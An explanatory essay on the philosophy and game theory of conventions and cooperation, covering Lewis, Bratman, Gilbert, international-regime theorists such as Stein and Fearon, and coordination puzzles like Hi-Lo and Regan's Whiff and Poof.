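In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's coordination games to turn Hume's idea into an exact definition. He was answering W. V. Quine, who had doubted that language could rest on convention, since people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. Lewis replied that a convention can begin without an agreement. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes, and the two speakers could resume only if one rang back while the other waited. Residents soon fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back. It would have worked almost as well for the other person to ring back, or the older of the two. A focal point or luck can start such a practice, and each success then gives people a precedent to follow.

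Lewis refined his definition in stages. The version that philosophers discuss most, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if and only if five things are true, and are common knowledge in that population:

1. Everyone conforms to it. All drivers keep right. (Lewis's final version allows some exceptions.)
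2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. Every driver likes it when all keep right or all keep left, and dislikes a mixture.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. If only one driver might still go left, all the drivers want that one to keep right, whoever it is.
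5. Everyone would also prefer that everyone conform to some other regularity, incompatible with this one, provided that at least all but one conformed to that. If nearly everyone kept left, all the drivers would want the last one to keep left.

The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, and the fourth requires more than a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would have done better by acting differently. Lewis defined a coordination equilibrium as a combination of actions in which, in addition, no player would have done better if any one other person had acted differently. Two drivers who both keep right are in a coordination equilibrium. Two farmers who both stay at home are in a Nash equilibrium but not a coordination equilibrium, because each would have done better if the other had come to help.

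Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Economists and philosophers generally credit Lewis with the first rigorous analysis of the idea, according to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. To see what common knowledge adds, suppose each driver keeps right in order to match the others, but believes that all the others keep right out of habit and would do so whatever anyone else did. All five clauses are true of these drivers, but their practice is not a convention in Lewis's sense because none of them knows that the others also want to match.

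Lewis believed that people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth level ("I expect you to expect it" is the second), so he did not imagine drivers working through an endless series of thoughts. A driver who has seen many cars keep right can assume that an oncoming driver has seen much the same, though perhaps none of the same cars. She can then infer what that driver expects of her.

### How much common interest does a convention need?

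Lewis required only that "coincidence of interest predominates", meaning that the differences between the players' payoffs in any one cell of the table are small compared with some of the differences between cells. In one of his examples, two people want to meet and each slightly prefers a different place. He accepted this case, in which payoffs differ by at most 0.5 within a cell and by as much as 1.5 between cells. For the battle of the sexes, with the payoffs given earlier, the figures are 1 and 2. Whether that game qualifies is less clear because Lewis set no exact limit. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet the condition, since both figures are 5.

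Lewis also required at least two coordination equilibria in which any player who switched alone would do worse. This excludes Skyrms's example of two rowers who each have a full set of oars, because each prefers to row whatever the other does and so doesn't need to guess the other's choice. Lewis's coordination problems therefore exclude some situations in which people's interests coincide completely, as well as those in which their interests conflict badly.

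A practice can fail Lewis's definition of a convention even when nobody is tempted to defect. Suppose party guests want to dress like the majority, but many of them are nasty and would also like a few badly dressed people to sneer at. If all the guests dress alike, nobody would gain by having worn something else, so nobody is tempted to defect. But each nasty guest wishes that an enemy had come in the wrong clothes. That violates the fourth clause, and Lewis denied that these guests have a convention, though he conceded that readers' first impressions might differ.

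Driving on the same side of the road easily passes the test, even though the police enforce it. Suppose a fine takes 0.2 from any driver who keeps left in the matching game. Two drivers who both keep left get 0.8 each instead of 1, but a driver who expects the other to keep left still does better by going left (0.8) than by going right (0). Lewis concluded that such punishments are superfluous when they agree with the convention and outweighed when they go against it. Drivers in Sweden kept left until 1967, and one driver would have gained nothing by switching to the right early.

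Language was the convention Lewis most wanted to explain. People in parts of Wales speak Welsh because their neighbours do and they want to communicate. Some may prefer the language of their ancestors to that of their conquerors, but few would give up communicating to speak it, so common interest predominates. Tyler Burge objected to the demand for common knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He imagined an isolated society whose members are taught by their religion that theirs is the only possible language. They can't know that the fifth clause is true, yet Burge thought their language was plainly conventional.

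In 1975, Lewis described the convention behind any language as one of truthfulness and trust, so on his account someone who lies in Welsh is using Welsh but breaking its convention. Critics doubt that this convention sustains itself as the rule of the road does. Nearly every driver wants to avoid a crash, so expecting others to drive on one side gives her a reason to do the same. But a speaker who wants to deceive has a reason to lie because others trust her. Whenever people talk, then, choosing Welsh over English is a coordination problem, while choosing whether to tell the truth can involve a temptation to defect.

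Whether property counts as a coordination problem depends on the payoffs that a theorist assumes. Lewis counted the division of grazing land as one, but only after supposing that nobody ever thinks it worthwhile to take someone else's portion. Hume, who also traced property to convention, thought the desire for possessions "insatiable, perpetual, universal" and saw property as the means of restraining it.

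The economist Robert Sugden argued that conventions need not solve coordination problems and can also govern conflicts of interest. Suppose two people want the same object and a fight would do each of them more harm than the object is worth. If both follow the rule "fight if you already hold it, otherwise give way", neither gains by breaking the rule alone. But each would like the other to give way every time, so the rule fails Lewis's fourth clause. Sugden's other example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two academics swap houses every summer, each looking after the other's house as long as the other does the same. Their rule includes retaliation for neglect, and the person facing retaliation would always prefer that the other not carry it out.

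According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorist who wants to admit these cases mainly has to drop the fourth clause. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf holds that the result is closer to what Hume meant. Farmers who trade favours year after year would then be following a convention as much as the rowers are. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) says that Lewis's narrower account is still arguably the received view in philosophy. The paper deals with behaviour that helps a person's past and future selves coordinate. Someone who always leaves her keys on the same hook might be an example. If she can keep a convention by herself, then following one doesn't always mean cooperating with somebody else.

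### Norms that inform and norms that restrain

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished the rowers' problem from the farmers' problem and argued that each gives rise to its own type of norm. She held that certain norms are possible solutions to problems built into the structure of a situation, and described three such structures: prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems, and situations of inequality, in which one party is better placed than the other. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms*, gives honour, driving and private property as the respective examples. This is a third reading of property, as a norm that belongs to unequal situations.

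Piper was unsure how strong a claim Ullmann-Margalit was making, because some passages suggest only that these norms can be matched with the three problems. The doubt is fair, since a norm may fit a game and still have arisen for another reason. Almost four decades after the book appeared, Sunstein (2015), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, found its treatment of the first two types still convincing but thought the third needed much more work.

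The two types differ in what a person needs in order to comply. Once a driver learns that everyone here keeps right, she needs no further reason to do so. A farmer who learns that his neighbours will help him whatever he does still saves 1 by staying at home, so a norm of helping can work only if he loses something by refusing or is willing to forgo the gain. With the farmers' payoffs, the timing of that loss also matters.

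| Cost of refusing to help | R | T | S | P | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Refusing is dominant |
| 2, but only if the other man helps | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Both helping and neither helping are equilibria |
| 2, whatever the other man does | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | Helping is dominant |

The penalty might be a fine, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. In the middle row, the farmer minds refusing someone who helps him, but not someone who also refuses. He is no longer tempted to defect, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which helping is the better choice if he thinks the other man is more than 50% likely to help.

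In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri writes that norms of fairness, reciprocity and promise-keeping can "solve" mixed-motive games such as the prisoner's dilemma, or, better, "transform" them. She distinguishes conventions from social norms by the expectations each requires. People will follow a convention if they expect enough others to follow it. To follow a social norm, they must also believe that enough others think they should, and may be ready to punish them if they don't. Both kinds of compliance are conditional, but only a social norm requires people to give up something they could gain by breaking it.

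Sanctions do not explain all of this compliance. *The Rules We Live By* cites evidence that people sometimes obey norms with no obvious incentive and no personal commitment to what the norm stands for. Often they comply without thinking. A farmer who helps with the harvest because people there always do may never have considered what he would save by staying home.

What people care about can also change a situation from one type to the other. In The New Rambler's version of his review, Sunstein discusses Ullmann-Margalit's idea of a society made up entirely of conformists. If its members care most about conformity, and this is common knowledge, almost any decision can become a coordination problem. Hume's farmers would then help each other if helping were usual and stay at home if it were not, and the labour involved would hardly affect their choice.

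### Does cooperation lie in the intention?

We can tell little from payoffs about whether people are acting together. The philosopher Michael Bratman looked instead at what people intend, and in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) he gave three conditions for such activity. In his standard example, two people paint a house together.

One condition is mutual responsiveness, meaning that each painter adjusts to what the other does and intends. Another is commitment to the joint activity. Each must intend that the two of them paint the house, not just to cover some of its walls. The third is commitment to mutual support, so each is prepared to help if the other can't manage the ladder. Their detailed plans must also mesh. If one intends that they paint the house yellow and the other blue, the plans clash, but if one cares only about the colour and the other only about the price, they can find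 a paint that suits both. Bratman adds that all this must be common knowledge between them.

Strangers who keep right on a road can solve their coordination problem perfectly and still fail this test. They respond to each other, and by Lewis's fourth clause each also wants the other to keep right. A driver might flash her lights at a car that drifts across the line, but she does that to protect herself, and she would be just as happy if the other car turned off before they met. A painter who wanted to do the house with a friend, by contrast, loses something if the friend goes home. Bratman borrows a case like that of the drivers from Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers walk side by side on a crowded pavement. They adjust to each other skilfully to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together.

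The two painters can meet all of Bratman's conditions without any temptation to defect. Suppose both enjoy the work, and each would rather paint than watch, whether or not the other paints. Their payoffs are then ordered like those of Skyrms's well-equipped rowers, and neither has to guess whether the other will join in.

Gilbert thinks acting together takes more than matching intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view is that people act together when they are jointly committed to a goal, a belief or a principle and regard themselves as a "we". Two travelling companions have such a commitment, and each is responsible for helping if the other falls behind, whereas two passengers who happen to share a seat on a train have no such commitment. Gilbert calls the companions a "plural subject", and she does not think a list of what each separately wants and expects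 can fully describe them. Bratman disagrees, arguing in a later lecture, *Planning Theory of Acting Together*, that the ability to plan one's own activities over time, with certain further elements, is enough to explain how people act together on a small scale.

Gilbert defines a social convention as a principle of action that a group jointly accepts, so its members hold that they ought to follow it. She thinks there can be a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even where few people still send them, which Lewis's definition rules out. Drivers who have jointly accepted the rule of the road share a commitment in Gilbert's sense, even though no two of them have made a plan together. If each merely expects the others to keep right, they have a convention in Lewis's sense but no joint commitment. Gilbert later granted that Lewis's analysis may fit some social phenomena well,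 even if it misses others.

A test based on intention and a test based on payoffs can therefore give different results, and all four combinations occur. In the table, "tempting" means that each person would save something by defecting if defecting had no later consequences.

| | Tempting | Not tempting |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes Bratman's test** | Two farmers who plan both harvests as one job, though each could save himself a day's work | Two friends who both enjoy painting the house |
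| **Fails Bratman's test** | Two traders who never meet, and who send the goods only because cheats lose customers | Two strangers who each keep right |

The strangers have no temptation to defect and no joint activity in mind. If following the convention counts as cooperating in their case, it is because the two cars pass each other safely. The rowers have a stronger case for counting as cooperators on Bratman's account, since two men crossing a lake in one boat would usually intend to cross it together.

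The payoff test is more useful for repairing a failure. Drivers who collide because they guessed differently need a sign showing which side to take. A sign would not help Hume's farmers, who need a penalty, a continuing relationship or a reason to care about each other. The test also works where nobody can examine intentions, or where there are none. Skyrms has applied signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver must settle on what a signal means, to creatures ranging from bacteria to apes.

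The intention test better predicts what people will do when a plan goes wrong. If one painter sprains a wrist, we can expect the other to take over the high windows or postpone the job, while a passing driver owes the other driver no such help. Psychologists have used Bratman's idea to ask what is distinctive about humans. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, acting as a "we" gives human cooperation properties that other animals' cooperation lacks, including shared norms and institutions that grow more complex over generations. Used this way, intention distinguishes one kind of cooperation from another, and animals that share no plans can still cooperate.

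## Why say that cooperation needs a temptation to defect?

Two friends who both enjoy painting a house can pass Bratman's test even though neither is tempted to let the other down. Someone with a narrower view of cooperation would object that each was going to paint anyway. On this view, people cooperate only when they could gain by not cooperating.

Long (2019) took a version of this view in *Escaping the State of Nature*, an undergraduate thesis at Harvard. He put several reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring them rewards, into a game modelled on Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government. Long wrote that to explore cooperation meaningfully, "agents must face a social dilemma". If each agent's aims already fit the common good, "cooperation is achieved trivially". Trivial cooperation is still cooperation, so Long's claim is mainly about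 which situations are worth studying.

A stricter version defines cooperation as bearing a cost, *c*, to give someone else a benefit, *b*. If both players cooperate, each gets *b* − *c*, and if neither does, both get 0. If only one cooperates, that player gets −*c* and the other gets *b*. The temptation to defect, T − R, is therefore *b* − (*b* − *c*) = *c*. So there is a temptation whenever there is a cost, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *b* is also larger than *c*. Hume's farmers fit this definition, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, but the two drivers don't, because keeping left has no cost for them.

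The definition has to specify which costs count. Rowing is tiring, so a man who would rather row than sit still bears a cost in one sense. To exclude him, "cost" has to mean what a person loses on balance. But a trader who sends good parcels because she wants next month's orders also loses nothing on balance, and researchers who study the repeated prisoner's dilemma clearly mean to include her. The cost must therefore be what a person loses on balance now, before any later return. Even then, the definition only stipulates that the drivers are not cooperating, without giving a reason for excluding them.

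### Is there anything to overcome?

One reason is that people who want the same thing have no obstacle to overcome. This is true of Skyrms's two men in a rowboat, each with a full set of oars. Scholars of international relations call this kind of game "harmony".

| Harmony | Rower 2: row | Rower 2: rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Rower 1: row** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Rower 1: rest** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A man who rows gets 3 instead of 2 if the other rows, and 1 instead of 0 if the other rests. His rowing also gives the other man 2 more, whether the other rows or rests. Each man therefore does what is best for both by thinking only of himself, so two strangers with no common language would get 3 each on their first attempt.

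The drivers do face an obstacle, because neither can tell which side is best without knowing what the other will do. In the minimum-effort experiments, that kind of doubt was enough to leave large groups at the worst equilibrium. Coordination differs from harmony in that a player's best choice depends on the other player's choice.

| Game | Best choice if the other cooperates | Best choice if the other defects | What can keep players from the best joint outcome |
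|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Cooperate | Cooperate | Nothing in the payoffs |
| Hi-Lo ("cooperate" means Hi) | Cooperate | Defect | Doubt about what the other will choose |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Each gains by defecting |

Long's formal test for a social dilemma doesn't quite match his remark about aligned aims. The test, which he took from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, has four parts. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), better than cooperating with a defector (R > S), and better than an even chance of being the defector or the victim (2R > T + S). The game must also involve either "greed" (T > R) or "fear" (P > S).

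Harmony doesn't meet Long's formula for a social dilemma because it has neither greed nor fear, and the drivers' matching game doesn't meet it because R and P are equal. But Hi-Lo, with R = 2, P = 1 and both S and T at 0, meets every condition. It has fear because a friend who goes to the better café while the other goes to the worse one gets nothing. So by Long's formula, two friends who want exactly the same thing can face a social dilemma even though neither is tempted to defect.

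Long also used the word more loosely. He described robots that each move in a straight line until they meet an obstacle, then change direction. In doing so, they gather pucks into piles, and an onlooker would think they were working together. Long called such results "emergent cooperation" and wanted to produce it among his own agents. Nothing tempts these robots to defect, and they don't respond to one another's plans.

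In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) asked how states can cooperate when no single power dominates them, and he distinguished cooperation from harmony. He defined harmony as a situation in which actors pursue their own interests without regard for others and automatically help the others reach their goals. His standard example was the idealized market, in which self-interested buyers and sellers serve everybody. In his account, actors cooperate when they adjust their behaviour to what others want, or to what they expect others to want. If nobody tries to adjust and the actors get in each other's way, the result is discord.

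When Keohane wrote, "Without the specter of conflict, there is no need to cooperate," he had in mind conflict between policies, which can arise even when aims agree. So the line does not state the narrow view, though it sounds as if it does. Suppose two neighbouring countries each choose a width for their railway tracks, and neither cares which width as long as trains can cross the border. If each builds without regard to the other, the tracks may not fit together. The two countries' policies are not in harmony, and at least one country has to adapt.

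By Keohane's definition, a country that adapts its tracks for this reason is cooperating. Keohane didn't require the two governments to negotiate, since one could simply shift its policy towards the other's. He took this idea from Charles Lindblom, who called it "adaptive" adjustment. A driver who sees a car approaching on the left and moves left herself adjusts in this way. Coordination therefore counts as cooperation under Keohane's definition.

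Keohane's categories don't fit these games perfectly. If two drivers happen to pick the same side without considering each other, they haven't adjusted their behavior, so they haven't cooperated, but their game isn't one of harmony either. Two friends who wait in different cafés don't fit his account of discord, because he described governments that blame each other for their problems. He was writing about states, and his main example involves competing interests. Consumers gain from cheap imports, but the industries that lose from them ask for protection, and a government that grants it usually pushes the costs onto other countries.

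The lack of an obstacle is therefore a good reason to treat harmony separately. It might even be a reason to say that the two rowers are not cooperating, though Skyrms counts theirs as an easy problem of cooperation. But the drivers can fail to coordinate, so it is not a reason to exclude them.

### Does only a costly act reveal a cooperator?

A second defence of the narrow view is that we learn more about people's motives when they are tempted to defect. If someone helps us when helping also suits them, we can't tell whether they care about us. We have better evidence that they do if they help even though not helping would suit them better.

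To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the people in a town care about others and half care only about themselves. In the harmony game they all row, so seeing someone row still leaves a 50% chance that they care. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, suppose 90% of the caring people and 10% of the selfish ones cooperate. Someone who cooperates is then 90% likely to care, because nine in ten cooperators come from the caring half.

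Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) used this idea to build a reputation system in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. They simulated small populations of learning agents that played the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds at a time. An agent's public reputation rose by one when it cooperated and fell by one when it defected, because they considered choosing to cooperate in a social dilemma "a costly signal of social responsibility". In some simulations, agents could see these reputations and choose their partners.

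But once reputation matters, a selfish agent also has a reason to make the sacrifice. A good reputation attracts better partners, so the agent may gain more than it gave up. Dasgupta and Musolesi noted that if agents judge one another only by their latest action, an exploiter could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then take advantage of it. Each of their own agents learned only from its own rewards, and under several of the arrangements they learned to cooperate. So a sacrifice is good evidence of concern for others only if the person making it doesn't expect something in return.

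Self-interest also explains less than this defence assumes. It fully explains why the men row in the harmony game, but in Hi-Lo it supports meeting at either café. Neither selfishness nor kindness alone explains why both friends turn up at the better one, since two kind people could also fail to meet. Their meeting there shows that they can anticipate each other. Someone choosing a partner for a mountain climb would want to know whether the two of them could do that, as well as whether the partner would abandon them.

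Evidence about a motive doesn't settle what a word means. When a woman tells a stranger the correct time, we learn little about her honesty, because she has nothing to gain by lying, but she has still told the truth. In the same way, two people may cooperate without our learning anything about how they would behave under temptation. An experimenter who wants to know whether people will put a partner's interests before their own should use a game with a temptation in it. This rule for designing tests fits Long's remark about what researchers need in order to explore cooperation.

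Dasgupta and Musolesi defined cooperation as self-interested agents "performing actions that jointly improve the welfare of an entire group". This definition doesn't require a sacrifice, so it would cover two friends who meet at the better café. Their results also show why it matters whether we count sacrifices or joint gains. Agents ended up cooperating more often when outsiders punished misbehaviour than when agents punished their own partners, but populations in which agents punished their own partners earned more in total. Punishment by outsiders was therefore better judged by the number of cooperative choices, but not by the group's welfare.

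### Do the two problems need different remedies?

The best-developed case for separating the two problems comes from the study of international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states handle matters such as trade or air traffic. In the early 1980s, scholars in this field asked how states could work together with no government above them. Many modeled the problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

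Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, argued that states set up regimes for two reasons. Sometimes they share an aversion to an outcome that they may stumble into unless they coordinate. In other cases they share an interest in an outcome that none of them can reach by acting alone, because each would do better by cheating. Stein called the remedy for this second problem "collaboration". He argued that states can coordinate through a convention that enforces itself, but that to collaborate they need ways to watch for cheating and make sure everyone complies.

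Fearon (1998) reports in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that his examples of coordination included agreements on product standards, radio and air traffic. His examples of collaboration included the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided the market among producers. A pilot who ignores air traffic rules immediately endangers her own plane, while a coffee producer that sells more than its share earns extra money, at least until the others respond.

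Stein called an arrangement self-enforcing only if a state that breaks it suffers immediately, and because of its own act rather than what others do in return. The economist Lester Telser used the term more widely, to include arrangements that people keep because cheating would hurt them later. In the drivers' game, someone who leaves the agreed side gets 0 instead of 1 in that encounter, so the rule of the road is self-enforcing in both senses. A trader who cheats a regular partner gets 5 instead of 3 today and loses by it only when the partner stops cooperating, so honest trade between them can be self-enforcing in Telser's sense but not in Stein's.

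Hobbes's remedy for people who are tempted to cheat was force: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words". Long gave his learning agents a similar remedy by letting them set up a sovereign by majority vote, who then changed their rewards.

But punishment hurts the punisher too. In one scheme that Dasgupta and Musolesi tried, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 on balance, and the defector lost 3 as well. This combined loss of 6 each time may be worthwhile if it deters future cheating, but there would be no cheating to deter between drivers who merely guessed differently.

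Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, developed a similar contrast. He thought scholars were mistaken to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the single problem of collective action and cooperation. Some "cooperation problems", he wrote, have very different properties, by which he meant coordination games. He thus separated the two problems firmly but called both of them problems of cooperation. Stein did much the same in *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, which opens a later book of his. He presented coordination and collaboration as different kinds of international cooperation. Neither man took the difference in remedies as a reason to deny that coordination is a form of cooperation.

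Stein's distinction doesn't quite fit the drivers' case, however. In his dilemmas of common aversions, the states want to avoid the same outcome but prefer different ways of avoiding it, as in the battle of the sexes. He was inclined to say that states have no dilemma if they all prefer the same solution, and he suggested that they may have adopted a common calendar because their interests were in harmony. He also discussed a game with two equilibria, one of which every player prefers. He expected the players to converge on the better one, though he allowed that they might want a regime to give them information about each other. The minimum-effort experiments suggest that he was too hopeful, at least about large groups whose members can't talk to each other.

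Some games also have more than one remedy. Stein's own exception was chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. They could agree on who will swerve. That agreement is self-enforcing, because the driver who is due to swerve would get 0 instead of 2 by holding course. Or they could agree that both will swerve, which is fairer but tempts each to hold course and get 4. The first solution is coordination and the second is collaboration, so whether the players need anyone to enforce their agreement depends on which one they choose.

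### What if states disagree about the terms?

A self-enforcing agreement may still be hard to reach. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied how states dealt with broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing by satellite. He found that their main difficulty was agreeing on a point on the Pareto frontier, rather than preventing cheating. The frontier is the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

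In the battle of the sexes, both ways of meeting lie on that frontier. Two countries that have each built equipment to their own technical standard can be in the same position. Once they share a standard, neither gains by leaving it, but until then each has a reason to hold out for its own. The outcomes Krasner studied depended on what each state wanted and how much power it had, and a monitoring agency would have done little to change them.

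*Global Communications and National Power* also allows for cases of pure coordination, in which states have nothing to fight over. But Krasner's argument shows that the word "coordination" can make an arrangement sound gentler than it is. A weak state may spend decades following a standard it dislikes because the alternative is to be cut off. The arrangement is stable without enforcement, even though the weak state never thought it fair.

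According to Fearon, Krasner believed that problems of this kind were more common in international politics than problems of cheating. Fearon objected to choosing between the two. States considering an agreement on arms, trade or the environment can nearly always write it in several ways, and they will disagree about which is best, so they first have to bargain. Once they have a deal, each may be tempted to break it, so they also have to enforce it. Fearon treated bargaining as coordination with conflicting interests, and enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

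The two traders are in this position too. The payoff table starts with an agreed exchange, worth 3 to each of them if both keep to it. They first had to settle how much of one person's goods to swap for how much of the other's. Each would have liked better terms, but neither could cheat at that stage because they had not yet made a deal.

Fearon built a model to see how the two stages affect each other. Two states can choose between two deals. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers until one of them gives way, and both lose out while they have no agreement. They then cooperate under the chosen deal. If one state cheats, it gains until the other notices, and then both stop cooperating for good, as under the trigger rule in Skyrms's repeated game.

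Suppose, for illustration, that one deal gives the first state 0.8 a year and the second 0.2, while the other deal reverses the shares. A state gets 2 a year while it cheats unnoticed, and loses 1 a year whenever the two are not cooperating. Let *r* be the rate at which states discount the future, so a low *r* means they care a lot about later years.

In Fearon's model, the state with the smaller share will keep to the deal if *r* times the number of years it takes to detect cheating is at most ln((2 + 1)/(2 − 0.2)), or about 0.51. If the two states hold out at all, the expected time before one gives way is 0.6/(2.4 × *r*) years, where 0.6 is the difference between the two deals and 2.4 reflects what the states lose by waiting.

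| Discount rate *r* | Longest detection time at which both deals hold | Expected delay before agreement, if neither state gives way at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 5.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% a year | 10.2 years | 5 years |

In Fearon's model, cheating becomes less attractive when states care more about the future, because they have more to lose if cooperation ends. But they also have more to gain from a favourable deal, so they will hold out longer to get it, which can delay agreement. Snidal had already suggested that states expecting a long relationship might care more about who gets what, though he thought the stability of coordination would usually matter more.

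The model allows the states only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually agree on something in between. Fearon acknowledged this, and suggested that leaders who have built support for one offer at home may find it very hard to make another. The exact delays depend on these assumptions, but the conflict between the two effects is easy to recognize in long relationships.

Fearon's argument also weakens any attempt to judge which problem is more common by counting cases. States have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect nobody could enforce. The negotiations we observe will therefore tend to be ones in which enforcement looked manageable, where disagreement over terms will seem to be the main obstacle. A scholar who looked only at such negotiations could underestimate how often the fear of cheating keeps states from starting to talk.

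Coordination and enforcement are still distinct problems. Faster detection of cheating helps states keep a deal but doesn't help them choose which deal to make, and Fearon needed both stages in his model to explain why patience has opposite effects. He thought that some agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, are largely self-enforcing without special arrangements, but that these are very few. He rejected classifying a whole area of policy as one problem or the other.

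That is a problem for anyone who reserves "cooperation" for resisting temptation. Suppose France and the United States hold out so long over a trade concession that they never reach an agreement. Neither gets a chance to break one, so by this usage cooperation did not fail, although both lost the gains from trade. Fearon used the word both ways. He called the whole two-stage problem one of international cooperation, but wrote that states must bargain before they can "begin cooperating".

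One practical reason for the narrow usage is that an official who reads only that two agencies "failed to cooperate" won't know whether they need a shared timetable or an inspector. But reserving "cooperation" for cases with a temptation to defect would help her only if everyone who wrote to her did the same. She would do better to ask whether either agency stood to gain by letting the other down.

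## Why say that coordinating is already cooperating?

Suppose two agencies both wanted a joint inspection, and neither stood to gain by letting the other down. Each waited for the other to name a date, and the inspection never took place. On a broad view of cooperation, agents cooperate when they act together for a joint gain, whether or not any of them is tempted to defect, so these agencies failed to cooperate.

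Gold and Colman call success in games like Hi-Lo mutualistic cooperation and describe it as "clearly a form of cooperation". They contrast it with altruistic cooperation, in which people help others while making themselves worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An opponent could accept this distinction and still deny that the mutualistic case is cooperation. Supporters of the broad view therefore have to show that people who coordinate do more than pursue their own aims side by side. Their best argument comes from Hi-Lo, although the game seems too easy to support one.

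### Two footballers and a coach

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* (2016), sets the game on a football pitch. Player A has the ball, an opponent is closing in, and A's teammate B is free to shoot. A can pass left or right, B can run left or right, and they have no time to talk. If both go right, they have an 11% chance of scoring. If both go left, the chance is 10%, and if they go different ways it is zero. The game has the same payoffs whether each player wants a win bonus or cares only about the team, so selfishness can't be what makes it difficult.

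Both should obviously go right, but it is surprisingly hard to give A a reason to do so. Going right is better for A only if the probability that B goes right is more than 10/21 (about 48%), and B is in the same position. A therefore needs to know what B will do, which depends on what B expects A to do, and the payoffs don't resolve this circularity.

Sugden imagines the coach telling both players, the day before the match, to go right if this situation comes up. When A asks why, the coach says that going right gives them the best chance of a goal. A replies that this is true only if B goes right too. The coach points out that B is listening, but A says that the coach hasn't given B a reason either. A is being obtuse, but his logic is sound. The coach is telling the pair what to do together, while A is asking what he should do, given what he expects B to do.

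In a real dressing room, the coach's instruction to go right would work because A would expect B to follow it. But an instruction to go left would have worked just as well. A acts on his expectation about B, and the coach's reason for the instruction, that right is better, plays no part in A's decision.

Gold and Colman examine several ways out of the circle and reject them. A might assume that B is equally likely to go either way, which makes right worth 5.5 on average and left worth 5. But B can follow the same argument and would then certainly go right, which contradicts A's assumption. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed adding an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. They admitted this was a stopgap, since it assumes what needed explaining, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

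Kindness doesn't help either. Suppose each player values an outcome at some weighted average of his own payoff and the other player's. The two payoffs are equal in every cell of the table, so averaging them changes nothing. A trader who cared enough about her partner would no longer want to cheat, but two footballers would still have the same coordination problem however much they cared about each other.

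David Hodgson noticed this in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). An act-utilitarian performs the act with the best overall results, while a rule-utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it. According to Sugden, many philosophers at the time thought that rule-utilitarianism was only a special case of act-utilitarianism. Hodgson used a game like the footballers' to argue that it was not. Two act-utilitarians can care only about the general good, and know this about each other, yet have no decisive reason to choose the better option. Two rule-utilitarians do have such a reason, because the rule "go right" would do the most good if both followed it.

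*Thinking as a Team* (Sugden 1993) describes a case in which two prisoners have no temptation to betray each other. Each loses nothing if both stay silent, 1 if both confess, and 10 if only one confesses. Even so, silence is the better choice only for a prisoner who thinks the probability that the other will stay silent is above 9/19.

### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, treated this as a problem of cooperation and built a moral theory around it. His two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

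If neither pushes, each has chosen the best act open to him given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the total to 0. Each has therefore done all that act-utilitarianism requires of him, but the total is 4 less than if both had pushed.

The natural reply is that two sensible people would obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued roughly this, saying that rational, well-meaning and well-informed people would act as if they had planned their choices together. Regan agreed that the two should obviously push, but denied that act-utilitarianism makes this obvious. He thought its defenders were crediting their principle with whatever common sense can achieve.

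Arguing from symmetry instead gives the right answer for the original buttons only by luck. The argument is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so they must do the same thing, and pushing is the better thing for both to do. Regan answered with another table, in which the world is worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Two people who insist on acting alike will both push and get 3, when they could have had 4 by acting differently.

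Regan proposed that each agent should cooperate, with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best results possible given what the non-cooperators do. An agent first finds out who is willing and able to take part, then does his share of the best plan for that group. This theory needs an account of cooperating, and Regan argued that cooperating takes more than choosing the right button. Suppose Poof cares only about himself and pushes because he has misjudged what is good for him. Whiff, who wants the best result for the world, predicts this and pushes too. They reach the outcome worth 10, but they haven't cooperated, because Poof wasn't trying to.

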